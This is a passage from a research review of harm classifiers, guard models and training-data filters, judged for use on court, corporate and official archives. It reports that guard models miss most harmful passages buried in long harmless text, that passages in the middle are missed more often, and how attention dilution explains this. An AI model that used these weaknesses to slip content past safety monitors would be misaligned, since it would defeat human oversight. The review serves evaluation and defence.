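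A second benchmark, SafeNLP, avoids the circularity because it doesn't score any output. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to harmful and harmless sentences about 13 groups, and gives a higher score if the harmful ones are less probable. After training on BeanCounter, the scores rose by 6% to 21% for Pythia and by 3% to 7% for Phi, although Wang and Levy list four exceptions: the groups labelled "jewish", "latino", "mexican" and "physical disability". The sentences come from ToxiGen, which concentrates on implicit hate, so the higher scores are modest evidence that the improvement isn't limited to swearing. However, SafeNLP measures the models' behaviour, not how many harmful passages the filings contain.

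A low toxicity score from Perspective also doesn't mean that the filings are harmless, because Perspective wasn't designed to detect deception. The most harmful content in a company's annual report is more likely to be a lie about its finances than an insult. Wang and Levy moved about 300 million tokens from companies with known frauds into a separate set, and warn that the rest may still be misleading.

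### Guard models on financial questions

Guard models cover more kinds of harm than toxicity classifiers do. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four of them on material from the financial data company Bloomberg. Staff had tried to provoke unsafe answers from several question-answering systems that drew on sources such as news and company filings. At least three trained people labelled most of the resulting questions and answers. They judged 5,898 of 10,400 questions and 772 of 7,340 answers unsafe.

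The categories included market abuse, leaks of confidential information, defamation and unwanted financial advice, as well as familiar harms such as violence and hate. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions to measure false alarms. With their standard instructions, the guard models did as follows:

| Guard model | Recall on inputs | Recall on outputs | Precision on outputs | False positive rate on business questions |
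|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 47% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 32% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 37% | 0.0% |

A low share of flagged text can be misleading. The original Llama Guard's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 4% of the inputs, while people had labelled 57% of the inputs unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 3% of the outputs, although 10.5% of all outputs were unsafe. An auditor who used either model without human labels would have thought this material far safer than it was.

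Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "unsafe". The question "Should I buy SPY today?", about a stock market fund, counted as unsafe because a technology company may not be allowed to give investment advice. An investment adviser could answer it, and nobody would remove it from an archive. The original Llama Guard caught 1% of the 930 inputs in this category, but that rate is of little use to the owner of a court or company archive.

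The financial misconduct category is closer to what might be wrong with a filing. The classifiers' recall in that category ranged from 16% for ShieldGemma to 43% for AEGIS. No model flagged a question about how to keep a breach of environmental and governance standards out of a quarterly disclosure. The question is a request for help with concealment, but it uses only ordinary business language.

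The models also did poorly on a category they were built to detect, which covers violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm and crime. Recall ranged from 23% to 46%. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.94 on its developers' own test set. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because F1 depends on how common positive examples are and Gehrmann and colleagues gave credit only for naming the right category. Their definition of the category is also broader than usual. One of their examples asks who would win a cage match between two people. They accept that differences in definition explain part of the drop, but argue from examples that most of it has other causes. They also found that the models usually caught questions that closely matched the categories they were originally built for, such as violent crime.

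Describing the missing categories in the instructions substantially raised recall only for ShieldGemma. Its recall rose to 35% on inputs and 25% on outputs, but it then flagged 32.8% of the ordinary business questions. Llama Guard 3 gained one percentage point of recall on both inputs and outputs, while its false positive rate on those questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The original Llama Guard's recall on inputs fell from 7% to 2%. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had tied the models to their original lists of harms.

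None of this text was a filing. The inputs were short questions, many of them deliberate attacks, whereas filings are seldom written to trick the reader. The outputs are a closer match because they tended to be long and nuanced. Every model, with its standard instructions, had lower recall on the outputs than on the inputs. Newer models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI designed to follow a policy written by the user, may work better with unfamiliar categories.

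## Training-data filters: web pages that report harm and biology papers

Guard models are trained mostly on short prompts and responses, but filters for language models' training data must score whole web pages and research papers. Three recent projects built such filters, and each defined harm differently. Microsoft's HarmFormer is meant to detect pages that promote harm. *Deep Ignorance* removed documents containing biology that might help someone make a weapon. The third project removed single words instead of documents. None of the projects measured errors on court opinions, filings or official reports. The text they filtered is still closer to such documents than online comments are, because much of it discusses dangerous subjects in a neutral tone, and the first two filters often removed such text by mistake.

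### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Mendu and colleagues separate a page's subject from its intent. A safe page doesn't involve a harmful subject. A topical page reports on, analyses or warns against one, and a toxic page promotes the harm or explains how to do it. HarmFormer gives each page one of these three labels in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. For example, an explanation of ethical hacking is topical for illegal activity, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

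Under this scheme, a court judgment that describes an assault would be topical, and a developer could keep it while removing pages that encourage assaults. The distinction matters because topical pages can greatly outnumber toxic ones. In FineWeb, a large corpus of filtered web pages, Mendu and colleagues estimate that 3.5% of pages are topical for hate and violence and 0.3% are toxic. They link the high topical share to FineWeb's larger proportion of pages about news, health, law and society. A filter that mistook one in ten of the topical pages for toxic would wrongly remove 0.35% of the corpus, more than the 0.3% that is toxic. The imbalance would probably be greater in a criminal court's archive.

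### Test labels from experts and from GPT-4o

People labelled only one of the two main test sets, a set of 491 web pages. Mendu and colleagues started with a million random pages and had GPT-4o pick out about 50,000 with any connection to the five categories. They sampled from these to cover a range of topics and added some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts labelled each page independently, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pages received 167 toxic labels and 211 topical labels across the five categories.

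Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 on these pages, so it missed about half of the toxic ones. Each page received the score of its highest-scoring 500-character chunk. The unfamiliar form of the text may be one reason for the misses. Another may be that the experts' definition of toxic also covered misinformation and illegal trade, which Perspective was not built to detect.

Perspective's precision would be lower in an archive where harmful documents are rare. If each toxic label belongs to a different page, about a third of the test pages were toxic, and Perspective wrongly flagged about 21 of the other 324, or 6.6%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 1.5% in an archive where 0.2% of documents are toxic. The actual precision might be higher because the test set contains unusually many topical pages, but a criminal court's archive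 does too.

HarmFormer's headline result comes from the other test set, about 14,000 pages that GPT-4o labelled. Mendu and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and used its answers both to train HarmFormer and to test it. HarmFormer's overall F1 of 0.85 therefore measures how well it reproduces GPT-4o's labels, as Celadon's accuracy measured its agreement with Llama. Unlike Pleias, Mendu and colleagues also checked the larger model against a fair number of human labels:

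| Category | F1 of GPT-4o against the experts | F1 of HarmFormer against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activity | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Toxic in any category | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The first column may somewhat overstate GPT-4o's performance, because the instructions were refined to improve its results on the expert-labelled dataset. Even so, hate and violence is one of GPT-4o's two weakest categories and HarmFormer's weakest. HarmFormer found 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic for hate and violence, and 41% of the pages HarmFormer flagged in this category did not have that label. Both models do best on sexual content, probably because it has a more distinctive vocabulary.

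Mendu and colleagues give no result for HarmFormer on the experts' 491 pages, so its 0.85 cannot be compared with Perspective's F1 of 0.63. They do compare the two on 1,680 short texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset. HarmFormer had the higher F1 there (0.73 against 0.66) because its recall was higher (0.84 against 0.55), though its precision was lower (0.64 against 0.82). These figures imply that HarmFormer flagged about 21% of the harmless texts and Perspective about 5%. If the rates were similar on an archive with very little harmful material, Perspective would produce far fewer false alarms despite its lower F1.

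### Input length and pages that report an incident

Mendu and colleagues trained two versions of the model behind HarmFormer, one reading 512 tokens of each page and the other 1,024. Doubling the length raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.85. Training on their labelled pages made a much larger difference. With the input fixed at 512 tokens, it raised the F1 of HateBERT, a model built to detect abusive language, from 0.39 to 0.81. Part of that gain must come from learning categories that HateBERT had never covered, so it doesn't show how much seeing longer or more formal text helped.

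The small gain from a longer input suggests that the first 400 words or so are usually enough to classify a web page. In a long inquiry report, however, a harmful appendix would fall outside the input at either length.

Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that describe a harmful incident without justifying or promoting it, which Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages. A typical one repeats a hateful statement that one person or organisation made about another, as tribunal decisions often do. Such pages belong under the topical label, so most of the false positives occur in a case that the three-label scheme was meant to handle.

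Some of the errors come from the training labels, because GPT-4o also confuses reporting with promotion. HarmFormer could have learned the confusion from those labels. Expert labels for a few thousand reporting pages might fix that, but a longer input would not. Mendu and colleagues do not say what share of reporting pages HarmFormer gets wrong, so their finding shows the likely problem with court and tribunal documents but not how large it is.

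Other filters also flag text that people would keep. Stranisci and colleagues had two annotators review a sample of 500 web sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by training-data filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guard models. Disputed sentences were over-represented in the sample, so these figures are not error rates for the web as a whole. The annotators also had to weigh the harm of removing a sentence, so they may have kept some they found offensive.

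### A keyword list for biology

A keyword list doesn't distinguish reporting from promotion, and it can flag words unrelated to harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "slave" and "married to" were among the five most frequent matches for a list based on HateBase, a database of hate speech terms. A filter using that list could flag a parish register because it records marriages.

Developers still use keyword lists as a first step, however, because they take little enough compute to run over hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined a keyword list with a classifier to stop language models from learning biology that could contribute to a biological weapon. The writer's intent makes no difference here, because a careful research paper can be more useful to an attacker than an angry post calling for an attack.

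The filter's list of terms came from 15,231 papers that specialists had identified as relevant to the risk. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers and then checked that each was relevant on its own, which left 6,178. Some are very general, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their language models in two phases, with a larger share of scientific text in the second. Used alone, the list removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. In another version, a classifier scored the documents flagged in the second phase and removed only those above a threshold. This reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96% and kept about 3.9 million more of its 89 million documents.

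The classifier's review barely weakened the filter. Average scores on two tests of the unwanted biology were 39.7% without filtering, 29.9% with the list alone, and 30.4% with the classifier added in the second phase. Average scores on general benchmarks were 56.1%, 55.5% and 57.9%, respectively. Those benchmarks would not show whether a filter had deleted a health regulator's reports, but the list alone clearly removed a great deal of text for very little added benefit.

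The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which targeted text about AI, had a similar drawback. It flagged 9.30% of the data in the first training phase, and the paper describes it as probably unsuitable for production because it favours recall over precision.

### Long documents and the threshold

The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can read 8,192 tokens at once, or about 6,000 words. O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The filter could therefore remove a 300-page government report because of a single paragraph about a laboratory accident.

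The threshold was also very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was chosen because it removed about 5% of the documents in the second phase, not to meet a target error rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the same filter removed 2.02%, so about 59% of the documents removed at the lower threshold contained no chunk scoring above 0.5. Many of those documents may be harmless, but their scores don't prove that, because nobody established that the classifier was calibrated on this corpus.

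### Measured errors and harmless documents removed

In a test using mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the keyword list had 98% recall and 58% precision. When O'Brien and colleagues added web documents labelled by a language model, precision fell to 44%. This drop is weak evidence about web text in general, because the list had already flagged the added documents, so every harmless one counted as a false positive.

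For the same reason, the larger test could not find harmful web pages that don't contain the listed terms. The 98% recall applies to papers from the collection that supplied the terms and to versions of those papers rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The instructions for writing the lectures required keeping all technical terms, so it's not surprising that a keyword list still matched them.

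Based on the counts for the first test, the list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, most of which were biology papers or based on them. It flagged less than 10% of all documents in the actual training data. A false positive rate can thus vary several-fold with a collection's subject matter. The rate on biology papers may be the better guide for an archive of medical licensing decisions, while an archive of company filings would probably have a much lower rate.

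O'Brien and colleagues did not measure errors on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it would have been difficult. They acknowledge that the false positive rates are probably high, and they print random examples of documents that were still removed after the classifier reviewed them. Two are research papers, one reviewing whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel illness, and the other studying blood cells from people with hepatitis B. Both share vocabulary with the target papers, but nothing in the printed abstracts looks dangerous.

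Other removals are much further from biology, including a news item about the pandemic's effect on oil prices, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Non-technical discussion of COVID-19 was a common source of false positives. Institutional documents from 2020 onwards, such as government budgets, company filings and court judgments, are full of such discussion, so this error could easily affect them.

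One example, a translation exercise with English and French sentences about drought monitoring, appears to come from United Nations documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the French text may have confused the classifier, which they trained only on English. There are too few examples to estimate an error rate, but they show that the filter can remove documents written in an official tone.

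### Documents that are only partly medical

Deleting a whole document wastes useful text if only part of it is unwanted. Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this waste in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. A document classifier marked 18% of the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as medical. According to finer labels, only half of the tokens in those pages were medical, so deleting the pages would also remove the non-medical half.

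A document filter also lets unwanted text through. Only 23% of pages contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% contained some medical text but were at least 90% non-medical, so a filter must either delete these pages or leave the medical passages in.

Filtering whole documents is a bigger problem for long reports. Suppose a developer wants to remove one 300-word passage from a 30,000-word public inquiry into a hospital. A document filter must either delete the whole report, including 29,700 harmless words, or leave the passage in. A token filter could remove only the passage. If it also wrongly removed 1% of the harmless words, 297 would be lost, about as many as the passage contains.

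That 1% is optimistic, since Rathi and Radford put their best token classifier's error rate at 11%. If it made errors that often on the harmless part of the inquiry, it would remove about 3,270 harmless words to catch 300 harmful ones. Low prevalence reduces precision within a long document just as it does in a large archive. Even so, the filter would keep almost 90% of the harmless text that would be lost if the whole document were deleted.

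The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89) but filtered less effectively. The scores measure different tasks, and a page correctly labelled medical can still be half non-medical words. Rathi and Radford compared the filters by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, the unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computing to match document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match token filtering. In a separate test with thresholds from lenient to strict, token filtering removed less of the models' biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

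A newer study, Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026), gives a less clear result on that last point. They trained models with both kinds of filter and measured how badly the models predicted the correct answers to exam questions. Compared with document filtering, token filtering roughly doubled the harm to medical knowledge, as intended, but also roughly doubled the harm to biology. They did not match the two filters for strength, so the result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that removing single words doesn't always spare neighbouring subjects.

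Glarou and Jaggi also show how much harmless text a document filter must remove to catch nearly everything. They split each page into chunks, turned each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the lists before scoring the page. The same classifier gave very different results depending on how much text they removed:

| Documents removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
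| Highest-scoring, up to 5% of all text | 94% | 51% |
| Above the threshold with the best F1 | about 72% | 85% |
| Highest-scoring, up to 20% of all text | 45% | 99% |

The classifier's AUC was 0.98, but at 99% recall, more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. Averaging across chunks would also be a problem for a report with one harmful appendix, because hundreds of harmless chunks would outweigh the appendix. Averaging better suits the classifier's original purpose, because its labels depend on a page's main subject.

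### The cost of token labels

Labelling every word by hand would be very expensive, so Rathi and Radford automated it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to recognisable subjects. Other language models described the features and picked out the medical ones, leaving about 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation. This spreading lets the filter mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

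This procedure uses a model with nine billion parameters, so running it on an entire training corpus would take too much compute. Rathi and Radford ran it on a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from them to train a much smaller classifier, built on 224-million-parameter language models that read text in both directions. Running the classifier takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train the final language model. The labels are noisy, and the researchers chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results.

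In an easier method, a language model labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token took the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the resulting filters were only slightly less effective. The owner of an archive might therefore be able to train a token filter on labelled paragraphs, which people can produce much faster than word-by-word labels. This is untested on institutional documents, and quoted abuse may be harder to learn from coarse labels than medical vocabulary.

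### The unit of harm

The three filters differ both in what they treat as harmful and in how much text they remove:

| Filter | What counts as harmful | Most text read at once | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmFormer | Promoting harm | 1,024 tokens | The page |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology relevant to weapons | 8,192 tokens | The document, if one chunk scores too high |
| Token filter | Medical knowledge | 1,024 tokens | Single tokens |

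Filtering small units of text makes sense for dangerous knowledge. Instructions for making a poison are as useful to a reader in a court exhibit as in a manual, and the judge's disapproval does not make them safer. A filter can remove the instructions and keep the court's judgment. In one version of their method, Rathi and Radford replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, much like the black bars in a redacted file. An archive that did the same would at least leave a visible gap, unlike Pleias's rewriting.

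Insults and hate are different because their harm often depends on who is speaking and why, which readers can't tell from the offensive words alone. HarmFormer's page-level labels can in principle account for this context, but a single label per category can't distinguish a news report from the abusive reader comments below it, or a neutral inquiry report from the racist pamphlet in its appendix.

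A classifier can read a long passage and still mark only a few words of it. Rathi and Radford's token classifier already uses the text on both sides of a word to tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. With suitable labels, a similar model might learn to mark direct abuse and leave quoted abuse alone. However, they trained theirs to recognise a subject, and quoting a text doesn't change its subject. Their results are therefore good evidence for removing dangerous instructions from long reports one passage at a time, but they don't show that a token filter could tell a judge's own words from words the judge quotes.

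## Fifteen guard models on long inputs: why harmful passages are missed

Unlike a token filter, which labels each word, a guard model usually gives one verdict on its whole input. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues measured how that verdict changes when a harmful passage is inside a long harmless text. On average, guard models caught 73% of harmful passages in 256-word inputs and 23% in 32,768-word inputs. Most of the drop seems to come from dilution, meaning that the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of a longer input. The harmless text came from Wikipedia, so the exact figures may not hold for court opinions or company filings.

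### The planted passages

Chen and colleagues took short prompts and chatbot responses, already labelled harmful or harmless, from 17 safety benchmarks. They padded each text with English Wikipedia prose to one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The text appeared at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Each length had 2,200 inputs containing a harmful text and 1,600 containing a harmless one. The correct verdict for each input was the label of the text planted in it.

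The texts in most of these benchmarks average fewer than 200 words, so a typical passage makes up well under 1% of the longest inputs, which is roughly comparable to a death threat in the appendix of an inquiry report.

The Wikipedia filler was unusually clean because Chen and colleagues scored every excerpt with a group of guard models and dropped any that even one model flagged as unsafe. This helps keep the labels accurate, but it also removes the harmless passages most likely to cause false alarms. A real archive would contain such passages, so its false positive rates would probably be higher than the study's.

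### Recall and false alarms by length

The study reports 15 sets of results from 13 models. It counts two versions of Qwen3Guard twice, once treating "controversial" verdicts as unsafe (the strict reading) and once treating them as safe. These are seven of the 15:

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positive rate, 256 words | False positive rate, 32,768 words |
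|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78% | 37% | 17% | 14% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 7% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |

Recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points across the 15 models. The smallest drop was 15 points, for gpt-oss-safeguard, and the largest was 86, for WildGuard. At the greatest input length, WildGuard caught two of the 2,200 harmful passages, and ShieldGemma flagged nothing.

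Recall on safe text, the share of harmless inputs that a model judges safe, hardly changed on average. It rose by 1.3 points in the detailed results, although the paper's text describes a fall of the same size. The average combines opposite trends, with models raising fewer false alarms as the input grew in 11 of the 15 sets of results. Many of the harmless passages came from benchmarks designed to look dangerous, and extra Wikipedia text made these passages less noticeable too, so the drop in false alarms does not reflect better judgment. A model that flags little harmful or harmless text, as Llama Guard 3 does at the greatest length, can make a harmful archive appear safe.

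The other four sets got worse, mainly because of unparseable output. A guard model has to answer in a fixed format, such as the word "safe" or "unsafe", so that a program can read the verdict. At 32,768 words, WildGuard broke the format for 40% of inputs and Nemotron Guard V3 for 36%. Chen and colleagues counted every unparseable answer as wrong, so it became a miss on a harmful input and a false alarm on a harmless one. Such answers therefore probably account for most of WildGuard's 43% false positive rate. In practice they are less dangerous than a wrong "safe", because a program can detect them and send the document to a person.

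WildGuard's longest inputs, at 32,768 words, also exceeded its context window. That many English words come to more than 40,000 tokens, and WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, for which Mistral lists a window of 32,000 tokens. But WildGuard's recall had already fallen to 14% at 4,096 words, which fit easily within the window.

It isn't clear why gpt-oss-safeguard held up so well. OpenAI built it to reason about a written policy before giving a verdict, but reasoning alone can't explain the result. Two other guard models that reason first did much worse, with GuardReasoner falling from 88% to 45% and Nemotron Reasoning from 77% to 15%. gpt-oss-safeguard was also the largest model tested, at 20 billion parameters. It still wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless inputs.

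The position of the harmful passage mattered more as inputs got longer. In 256-word prompts, recall was 7 points higher for passages at either end than for those in the middle, and the gap grew to 31 points at 16,384 words. For chatbot responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points. A harmful paragraph in the middle of a long judgment may therefore be harder to catch than one in the opening summary.

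### Dilution and length

In the main test, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of a longer input, so the test can't show whether length or dilution causes the misses. As a control, Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful passage to fill inputs of the same length, so all of the text was harmful.

Average recall across the 13 models, with each model counted once and Qwen3Guard read strictly, fell from 76% to 25% (51 points) in Wikipedia filler. With the repeated passage, it fell from 85% to 67.5% (18 points). If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points.

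That division is rough. Repeating a threat hundreds of times gives a model hundreds of chances to detect it, which could hide some of the difficulty that length causes. But the 18 points include failures that have little to do with judging harm, such as inputs too long for a model's context window. The gap between the two tests is still large enough that dilution is more likely to be the main cause.

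The control removed the harmless surroundings as well as the dilution. A guard model may have learned that encyclopedic prose is usually safe, or may treat a threat in the middle of an article as quoted material. Either tendency would lower recall for passages in Wikipedia filler but not among repeated copies. Henderson and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when added context lowered the toxicity scores of sentences from court documents, although Chen and colleagues had the advantage of starting from passages with independent labels.

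### Attention, margin and verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside six of the guard models. Language models of this kind combine information from different tokens through attention. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head gives every token it reads a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The conversion is called softmax. For token k with score e(k),

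weight of token k = exp(e(k)) / Σ exp(e(j))

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the input. Every added token makes the sum larger, so the weight of each existing token falls unless its score rises.

Suppose an attention head gives each token in a 100-token harmful passage 20 times the weight of a filler token, which corresponds to a score about 3 points higher. In a 300-token input, the passage receives 2,000 units of weight and the filler 200, so the passage gets 91% of the attention. In a 43,000-token input, each harmful token still gets 20 times the weight of a filler token, but the filler now receives 42,900 units in total, and the passage's share drops to about 4%.

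Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that some of this spreading is unavoidable. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no token in an input of n tokens can have a weight above exp(δ)/n at the standard softmax temperature. They also showed that δ has an upper limit in any standard model with a fixed vocabulary, so every token's weight must approach zero as the input gets longer.

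The theorem doesn't show that this happens at lengths people use. On about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model. If δ stayed the same at 43,000 tokens, a head with that average value could give no token more than about 0.7% of its attention. But the largest δ was 14.8, and for that head the limit has no effect until the input exceeds roughly 2.6 million tokens. Some heads can therefore still concentrate their attention on a few words in a very long document.

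Measurements in guard models fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues recorded attention just before each model gave its verdict. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention going to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the share going to the filler rose. This drop was small compared with the 128-fold increase in length, so the models limited dilution quite well, but not enough to prevent misses. When copies of the harmful passage filled the input, their share of attention rose with length.

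A model's margin is its internal score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". If those are the only options, a margin of 2 means an 88% probability of "unsafe", and a margin of −1 means 27%. The verdict changes when the margin crosses zero. In all six models, the margins for harmful inputs shrank as the Wikipedia filler grew, and in several models many became negative. Repeating the passage instead of adding filler caused no general decline in the margins.

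A model may still retain the information when its margin shrinks. If harmless inputs also score lower, harmful ones may still score above them, and a lower threshold for long inputs could recover some of the misses. Chen and colleagues used each model's stated verdict, so their recall figures don't measure how much a lower threshold would help.

The researchers checked whether attention to the harmful passage, margin and recall move together for reasons other than length. Across 48 combinations of model and length, they removed the part of each quantity that length predicts, then correlated what remained. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. They describe this as consistent with the proposed chain but not as proof of it. The calculation adjusts for length but not for the model, so a generally better model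 could have both more attention on the passage and higher recall without one causing the other.

### Tests that changed the attention

Changing one step and measuring the result gives stronger evidence. For inputs of 8,192 words or more, Chen and colleagues blocked the models from attending to anything except the harmful passage and the standard instructions. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left the same amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, the models flagged 24.0% of the inputs.

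The first result shows that the models could still recognise most of the passages without the filler. Chen and colleagues also argue that the second result rules out shorter input as the reason for the recovery. That doesn't follow, because hiding the passage left nothing harmful to recognise. A model might still do better on a shorter input that contains the passage. The repeated-passage control separates the effects of length and dilution better than this test.

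The models classified 24.0% of these inputs as unsafe, even though the only unblocked text was filler that other guard models had classified as safe. Blocking most of the text may have caused these false alarms. If it didn't, the models may also have flagged some of the full inputs because of the filler rather than the harmful passage, in which case their recall on long inputs is even worse than measured.

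In another intervention, Chen and colleagues left all the text visible and increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to harmful passages than to filler. Multiplying that attention by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict, but the gain is much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler. The filler probably also interferes in other heads and at earlier points in the text, which this test did not change.

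The test only works if the location of the harmful passage is already known, so nobody could use it to screen documents. A practical version makes the selected heads concentrate more on whichever tokens already score highest. On held-out planted passages, with all lengths combined, this raised the six models' average F1 from 0.65 to 0.76, but it also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 22%. Splitting the input into chunks raised F1 further but caused more false positives.

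*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses the same spreading of attention to explain why language models can fail to find the right document in a very large collection. One remedy it tests multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so that a high-scoring token's advantage grows with the collection. Guard models could in principle use the same correction, but it changes how the whole model works and would probably require retraining.

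### Classifiers that keep their recall

Some classifiers lose little or nothing on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text. The probes had to detect requests for help with hacking, either alone or alongside computer code that made the input up to a million tokens long.

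| Classifier | Short requests missed | Requests in long code missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe trained on short inputs | 10% | 88% |
| The same type of probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% |

The two sets contained different requests, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the drop from 88% to 1% shows that the probe could handle long inputs and mainly lacked suitable training data. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, which may be one reason developers avoid it.

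Gemini 2.5 Flash received instructions but no special training for the task, yet it missed no more harmful requests in long code than when the requests appeared alone. The cheaper Flash Lite missed five times as many. The models in *LongGuard* are also small by current standards, and Chen and colleagues say that developers train guard models almost exclusively on short text. Their results are therefore a warning about downloadable guard models, and large general models may do much better.

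One small moderation model was trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, according to a description published by FriendliAI, which hosts AI models. Its developers advise users to stay within that range, although the model can accept 256,000 tokens. The amount of text a classifier can accept is therefore a poor guide to how much it can judge reliably.

### Lists of comments with a known share of harm

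In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful, a more detailed question than whether an input contains harm. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and the sentences came from tweets and Wikipedia comments. Most lists had between 600 and 6,000 tokens, and 5% to 50% of the content was harmful.

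Recall fell as the lists got longer. It also fell when Ghorbanpour and Fraser diluted a fixed number of harmful sentences with more harmless ones. Because they varied length and the share of harmful sentences separately, their results suggest that length matters even when the share stays the same. But at the same share, a longer list contains more harmful sentences to report, which makes the task harder. A guard model that has to find only one harmful passage doesn't face that problem.

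The models balanced the two kinds of error best when about a quarter of the list was harmful, a share that institutional documents will rarely come close to. The models also did worse on implicit harm than on explicit harm, which matters for official prose. When it judged sentences one at a time, for instance, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences and 59% of implicitly offensive ones. Harmful sentences near the end of a list were usually the hardest to find, whereas the guard models did better at both ends of a prompt than in the middle. Advice about which part of a document to check by hand may therefore not transfer from one classifier to another.

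Judging each sentence on its own avoids dilution, but the models then flagged far too much harmless text. On a set of Wikipedia comments in which 11% were toxic, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic ones but flagged 37% of all comments, and only 28% of those it flagged were toxic. Its false positive rate was therefore about 30%. At that rate, a harmless report of 1,500 sentences would produce about 450 false alarms. Formal prose would probably produce fewer, but even a 1% rate would leave 15 sentences for someone to check.

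In longer lists, the share of sentences the models flagged was much closer to the share that was actually harmful, but they often flagged the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together helps a model estimate how many are harmful, but not which ones. An auditor who compared only the two shares would miss those errors.

### Harmless documents added to a question

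Many chatbots look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether such documents affect guard models. They used three versions of Llama Guard and instructed two of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia excerpts.

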